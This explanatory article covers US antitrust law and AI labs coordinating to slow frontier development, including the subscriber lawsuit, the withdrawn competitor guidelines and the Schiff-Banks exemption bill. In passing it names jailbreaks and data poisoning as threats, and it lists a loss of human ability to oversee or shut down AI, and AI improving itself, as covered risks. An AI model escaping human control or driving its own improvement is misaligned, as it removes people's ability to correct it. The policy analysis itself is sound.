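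The plaintiffs allege that the four companies broke section 1 by agreeing to improve competing products more slowly than they would have under competition. They say subscribers get less for their money as a result, and they want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial. Stan notes in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) that the plaintiffs do not claim the companies' safety fears are fake. They object to private companies settling the matter among themselves, but not to the companies asking Congress, the White House or federal agencies for regulation.

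The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", in which Amodei's essay was the offer, the other executives' replies were the acceptance, and Lehane's remarks were the confirmation. They also trace the coordination back to the July petition, according to Associated Press reporting reposted by the technology news site Slashdot. They argue that the request for a waiver shows that the companies understood the legal risk, and that Altman's refusal to wait shows that they went ahead on purpose.

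Public statements can be evidence of an agreement, and an illegal agreement does not have to be secret or written down. But anyone alleging an agreement from these statements would still have a lot to prove. An executive who praises a rival's proposal has not necessarily promised to follow it, and the reported replies do not specify how much anyone would slow down, or when. Amodei described coordination between companies as a future step and asked for government help with it.

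Lehane's confirmation is better evidence because it shows direct contact between competitors. But the weeks of safety work could have concerned test methods or security, which the labs can discuss with much less legal risk. The case against SpaceXAI looks weaker than the case against the other labs, because Lehane named only Anthropic and Google DeepMind as OpenAI's partners.

Harm may be even harder to prove than agreement. Under the per se rule, the plaintiffs would not have to show that the agreement damaged competition, but to collect damages they would still have to show that it caused them a loss. They would need to estimate how good the models would have become without the alleged agreement and how much less the actual models were worth. A slowdown could hardly have had a measurable effect on any product in the six days before they sued. Amodei also predicted that progress would "still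 seem fast", so subscribers might see their service improve while arguing that it should have improved more.

A small loss to each subscriber could still be expensive for the companies. If ten million subscribers each pay $20 a month, and a slowdown makes the service worth 5% less, each subscriber loses $1 a month. The law triples that to $3, so the companies owe $30 million for every month of the slowdown. The request for an injunction is also easier to support than the claim for damages, because the plaintiffs need only show that they are threatened with a loss.

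### Anthropic's unilateral steps

Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, put more weight on legislation and on what Anthropic could do alone. He proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing the frontier. He said Anthropic had already taken several "voluntary and unilateral" first steps towards these principles. One was the commitment to embedded evaluators, who had since begun work. He rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

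In November, Amodei also described the second step of his September plan differently. Originally, companies were to coordinate with each other on limits to progress. He now summarised the step as "democratic governments and industry" working together to govern the pace of AI. He did not link the new wording to the lawsuit, but it moves the plan closer to the legally safest version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, in which the government imposes the pause.

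The word "unilateral" matters because section 1 prohibits only agreements, and a company that limits only itself has not made one. Anthropic can admit evaluators, delay a model or slow its own research without asking its rivals. It can also hope that they will copy it, which they can lawfully do if each decides for itself. But a court would look at what the companies did, whatever they called it. If Anthropic slowed down on an understanding with OpenAI or Google that they would follow, the step would no longer be unilateral.

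Embedded evaluators could later raise the same antitrust problem. In September, Amodei called them the key to verifying any commitments on pacing. An evaluator who checks one company against its own promises creates little antitrust risk. But if several labs promised to slow down whenever evaluators found a danger at any one of them, the arrangement would closely resemble Alaga and Schuett's shared auditor and raise the same legal doubts.

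## What did the withdrawal leave uncertain, and what could replace the guidelines?

The withdrawal removed the agencies' published account of how they judged cooperation between competitors, but it did not change the law. Companies now have to work this out from court decisions. The agencies could write new guidance to reassure labs about sharing safety information and testing each other's models, but guidance cannot protect an agreement to slow development from private lawsuits. For that protection, labs would need a new act of Congress or the government's formal approval under an existing one.

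### Why the agencies withdrew the guidelines

The agencies withdrew the guidelines on 11 December 2024. The FTC's commissioners had voted for this by three to two. In a joint statement, the Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission gave four main reasons:

- Courts had decided many significant cases about collaboration since 2000.
- The guidelines relied on older policy documents that the agencies had since replaced or withdrawn.
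- The safety zones risked creating "safe harbors that have no basis in federal antitrust statutes".
- The guidelines did not deal with newer business practices and technologies, including AI and pricing by algorithm.

The first reason is weaker than it looks. The agencies cited, among other cases, *United States v. American Airlines Group* (2024), in which a federal appeals court upheld a ruling against an alliance between American Airlines and JetBlue in the northeastern US. The case matters to labs because it shows that a real joint venture can still be illegal. But the court used the rule of reason, the same test the guidelines had explained, and the agencies admitted that parts of the guidelines might still be accurate.

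The agencies were right that no statute created the safety zones, but the zones were only a promise about when the agencies would ordinarily choose not to sue. If such a promise needs a basis in statute, the agencies cannot make a similar promise for AI safety either.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, pointed out that rapid technological change had also prompted the original guidelines. The rise of AI was therefore a good reason to update them rather than withdraw them without a replacement.

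The two dissenters objected for different reasons. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, accepted that the FTC should revisit its guidance periodically, but objected to doing so 40 days before a new president took office. Holyoak objected mainly that the agencies had offered no replacement, which left businesses "grasping in the dark". Bedoya (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*, replied for the majority that businesses could mistakenly rely on flawed guidance, and that the joint statement directed them to the relevant cases. Holyoak thought this assumed that every business has "antitrust lawyers on speed dial". A start-up that finds a dangerous flaw in a model may not have such lawyers, though the largest AI labs do.

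Some accounts date the withdrawal to 2023, probably because the agencies withdrew a different set of documents that year. The DOJ withdrew the agencies' enforcement policy statements on health care in February 2023, and the FTC did the same in July. Those statements contained their own safety zones, including one for certain kinds of information sharing, as DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026) notes. Lawyers in other industries had often used that zone as a rule of thumb.

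### What changed for AI labs

The withdrawal on 11 December 2024 did not change which agreements between labs were lawful. Section 1, the 1993 research act and the court decisions stayed the same, and private plaintiffs could sue as before. The agencies cautioned against reading the withdrawal as a change in how they would scrutinize collaborations, according to Morgan Lewis' *FTC and DOJ Withdraw Guidelines for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024). They also kept their 2014 statement on cybersecurity and repeated its main conclusion, that well-designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns.

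Losing the guidelines' published method and worked examples matters more to labs than losing the safety zones, which would rarely have covered the largest labs. Lawyers can reconstruct much of the method from court decisions, which established the rule of reason and the ancillary restraints doctrine, and the law firm ArentFox Schiff told companies to consult those decisions. Other parts came only from the agencies, so a lab can no longer assume, for example, that enforcers will be satisfied if three independent research efforts remain outside a joint project.

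This uncertainty matters most when a lab has to act quickly. In Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, writers from the Law Reform Institute, which supports an AI exemption, describe a researcher who finds a risk that also affects rivals' models. They argue that the law is not clear enough for the lab's lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts directly. A legal review takes time, and a busy researcher may decide not to ask for one.

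### The 2026 inquiry

On 23 February 2026, the agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidance. Ferguson, by then the FTC's chairman, said the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark". Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Antitrust Division, called replacing the guidelines "key to promoting certainty". The FTC and the DOJ asked three main questions:

- Which topics need guidance, such as joint licensing or conditional dealing with competitors?
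- Which new technologies and business models need it, such as algorithmic pricing, data sharing or collaboration on labor?
- Which legal, economic or technological developments should any revision take into account?

The agencies did not mention AI safety in these examples, but several respondents did. According to Just Security, those who asked for guidance on AI security collaboration included RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Law Reform Institute, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute and Alden Abbott of the Mercatus Center.

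The Competitive Enterprise Institute wanted a safe harbor for work on both security (stopping outsiders from compromising a system) and safety (making sure the system behaves as intended). It gave an example of the legal doubt. In April 2026, Anthropic gave companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft early access to its Mythos model for defensive security work, and a commentator warned that this coalition risked violating section 1.

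The institute also endorsed limits that Abbott, a former FTC general counsel, had proposed. Companies would lose the safe harbor if they made a naked agreement on price or output, or exchanged sensitive information that their project did not need. Even this generous safe harbor would probably not cover a pause unless the pause supported a larger joint project.

The agencies had not issued any guidance on AI security when the Law Reform Institute's writers made their case, some time after late July 2026. In November, antitrust experts were still discussing guidance that the agencies might provide.

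### What the agencies can offer

The agencies could replace the guidelines with a general document or a shorter statement about AI alone. Their 2014 statement on cybersecurity is the obvious model for an AI statement. Companies had been reluctant to share information about cyberattacks because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies responded that antitrust law was not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing".

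That statement helps labs that exchange technical data about attacks, such as the internet addresses attackers use. The Competitive Enterprise Institute argued that it does not adequately cover newer problems, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning. A new statement could cover these problems and explain how labs may test each other's unreleased models. Felstead thinks the agencies could also signal that they will analyze good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

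Like the 2000 guidelines, any such document would not bind courts, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. The agencies could also withdraw it, as they withdrew the guidelines in 2024.

A lab that wants a more specific answer about a proposed arrangement can ask the DOJ for a business review letter or the FTC for an advisory opinion. A favorable answer is more useful than general guidance because it addresses the lab's own facts, but customers can still sue, and the DOJ can later change its position.

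These procedures often take months, which an article in Just Security calls too slow for urgent collaboration. The delay is a serious problem if a lab needs to warn its rivals about a new jailbreak this week, but it matters much less for a joint testing program that will run for years. Labs could apply for a letter on such a program now, and a published answer would also inform other labs.

### A government-sponsored agreement

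Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 offers stronger protection without new legislation. It allows the president, or an official acting for him, to bring companies together to make a voluntary agreement that helps the national defense. The attorney general must first consult the FTC's chairman and find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve the purpose. Companies that follow the agreement then have a defense against federal and state antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

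The law's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, so an agreement to limit access to models that can carry out major cyberattacks might qualify. A general slowdown would be harder to justify, and the government would have to want it.

Informal encouragement from officials does not shield companies from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved of their scheme to support gasoline prices. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because the companies had not obtained the formal approval that Congress required. Labs would face a similar problem if officials mediated their talks, as Amodei suggested in September, but no statute protected them.

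### The Schiff-Banks bill

Congress went further than the agencies' 2014 statement when it passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act exempts companies from antitrust law when they share certain information about cyber threats or help each other deal with them. The Just Security article concedes that the act may not have changed much about what was legal, but says it made the law far clearer. Congress originally set the act to expire in 2025.

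On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a similar exemption for AI. The Law Reform Institute had developed its own proposal the year before and advised the sponsors' offices. Members of the House introduced a companion bill the same day. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors for the House bill.

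The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers six kinds of risk:

- theft, copying or weaponization of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that significantly threatens national security;
- substantial help in making or using chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system;
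- AI that improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the harms above;
- vulnerability to unauthorized access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

The bill would allow companies to exchange information and assistance on these risks. Unlike the 2015 act, it would also allow them to agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI. They would have to send the DOJ written notice beforehand, describing the risk and the planned restriction.

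Suppose a lab discovers that its new model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus. It agrees with two rivals that none of them will release a similar model for 60 days. The labs would have to notify the DOJ before the delay began but would not need its permission. If a subscriber sued, the labs would have to prove they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk. The bill defines "exclusive purpose" to mean that no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action served any other purpose.

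This test may be hard to pass because labs have a commercial motive as well as a security motive for stopping distillation attacks, and a plaintiff could argue that the commercial one is more than insubstantial. The same problem would arise if a lab welcomed a pause partly because it was running short of computing power.

The bill would also require companies that receive information to have internal controls limiting its use for other purposes. The DOJ could seek an injunction if the labs failed to prove their purpose, or if their conduct was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. A pause that gave a less careful foreign developer time to catch up might meet the second condition.

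The bill states that its protection for sharing information does not permit price fixing, market division or boycotts, but it contains no matching statement for agreements to delay. The notices would also be exempt from public disclosure, so customers might never learn that such an agreement existed.

The bill would not protect any slowdown that the four companies in the *Buist* case had already agreed on, unless they had notified the DOJ first. It might protect a future limit on AI systems that build their successors, because self-improvement is on the list of risks. But labs would have to identify a specific danger, and a general wish for slower progress would probably not be enough.

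Felstead suggests a more modest change. Congress could amend the 1993 research act, which currently excludes agreements that restrict output, to cover restrictions demonstrably linked to reducing risk. The restrictions would have to be temporary, transparent and open to review. This would spare labs the per se rule and, if they notified the agencies, triple damages. They could still lose under the rule of reason, because courts do not accept public safety as a justification for harming competition.

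| Option | Who must act | Effect on the agencies | Effect on private and state suits | Could it cover a pause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New guidelines or an AI policy statement | Agencies | States their enforcement policy, which they can change | No protection | Unlikely |
| Business review letter or FTC advisory opinion | DOJ or FTC, on request | States one agency's view of one arrangement | No protection | Only if the agency approves |
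| Amended 1993 research act | Congress | Rule of reason | Rule of reason, with lower damages after notice | Yes, but labs could still lose |
| Section 708 agreement | President and attorney general | Antitrust defense | Antitrust defense | If the government sponsors it |
| Schiff-Banks exemption | Congress | Antitrust defense, but the DOJ can seek an injunction | Antitrust defense | Yes, for the listed risks |

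### The dispute over an exemption

Supporters of an exemption argue that some safety measures work only if several labs adopt them together. A lab that delays a risky model on its own may lose customers to less cautious rivals. A lab may also limit a new model to trusted users so that Chinese developers cannot copy its abilities, but this achieves little if another American lab releases a comparable model to everyone. Yet an agreement between the two labs to limit access could look like an output restriction.

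The best evidence that antitrust law is holding labs back comes from Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director. He told Congress that copying had helped cut the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. According to Just Security, he also testified that the forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect copying, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns. This is stronger evidence than a general complaint about uncertainty because it identifies a discussion that did not take place, but Meserole represents companies that would benefit from an exemption.

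In September 2026, three days after Amodei asked for a waiver, Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He feared that regulation would keep new competitors out and that an exemption would make this worse, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). He described this as his personal opinion and said that President Trump would set the government's AI policy.

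Ferguson's position is consistent with his support for new guidelines, because guidelines explain the law while an exemption changes it. His worry about new competitors is a stronger argument against costly licensing rules than against the Schiff-Banks bill, which would protect small developers as well as large ones. But an exemption could harm customers if the few leading labs used it to compete less with each other.

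The administration later described the companies' request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect themselves from competition. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Amodei had publicly asked for much less, a narrow waiver for safety conversations. Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse and instead propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership.

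In *AI & Antitrust: The Bounds of Safety Cooperation* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether labs that agree to slow the release of new capabilities need special protection. Most opposed an exemption, though at least one was open to it, and many wanted guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another preferred guidance because the agencies could correct it more easily than Congress could correct a statute. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues that labs already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

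The experts' preference for guidance makes sense for sharing information and testing models, which are probably legal already. Guidance is less helpful to labs that want to agree on a pause. One panelist doubted that the agencies could lawfully weigh safety against harm to competition, given the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *Professional Engineers*. If the panelist is right, guidance cannot make an anticompetitive pause lawful.

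The two parts of the Schiff-Banks bill may therefore have different prospects. In April 2026, the administration promised to help companies coordinate against foreign copying of their models, which is close to what the first part would allow. The second part would permit the kind of agreement the administration later criticized. Earlier in 2026, senators also sought a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense policy bill and secured one before later negotiations, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Congress could protect information sharing first and deal with pauses separately.
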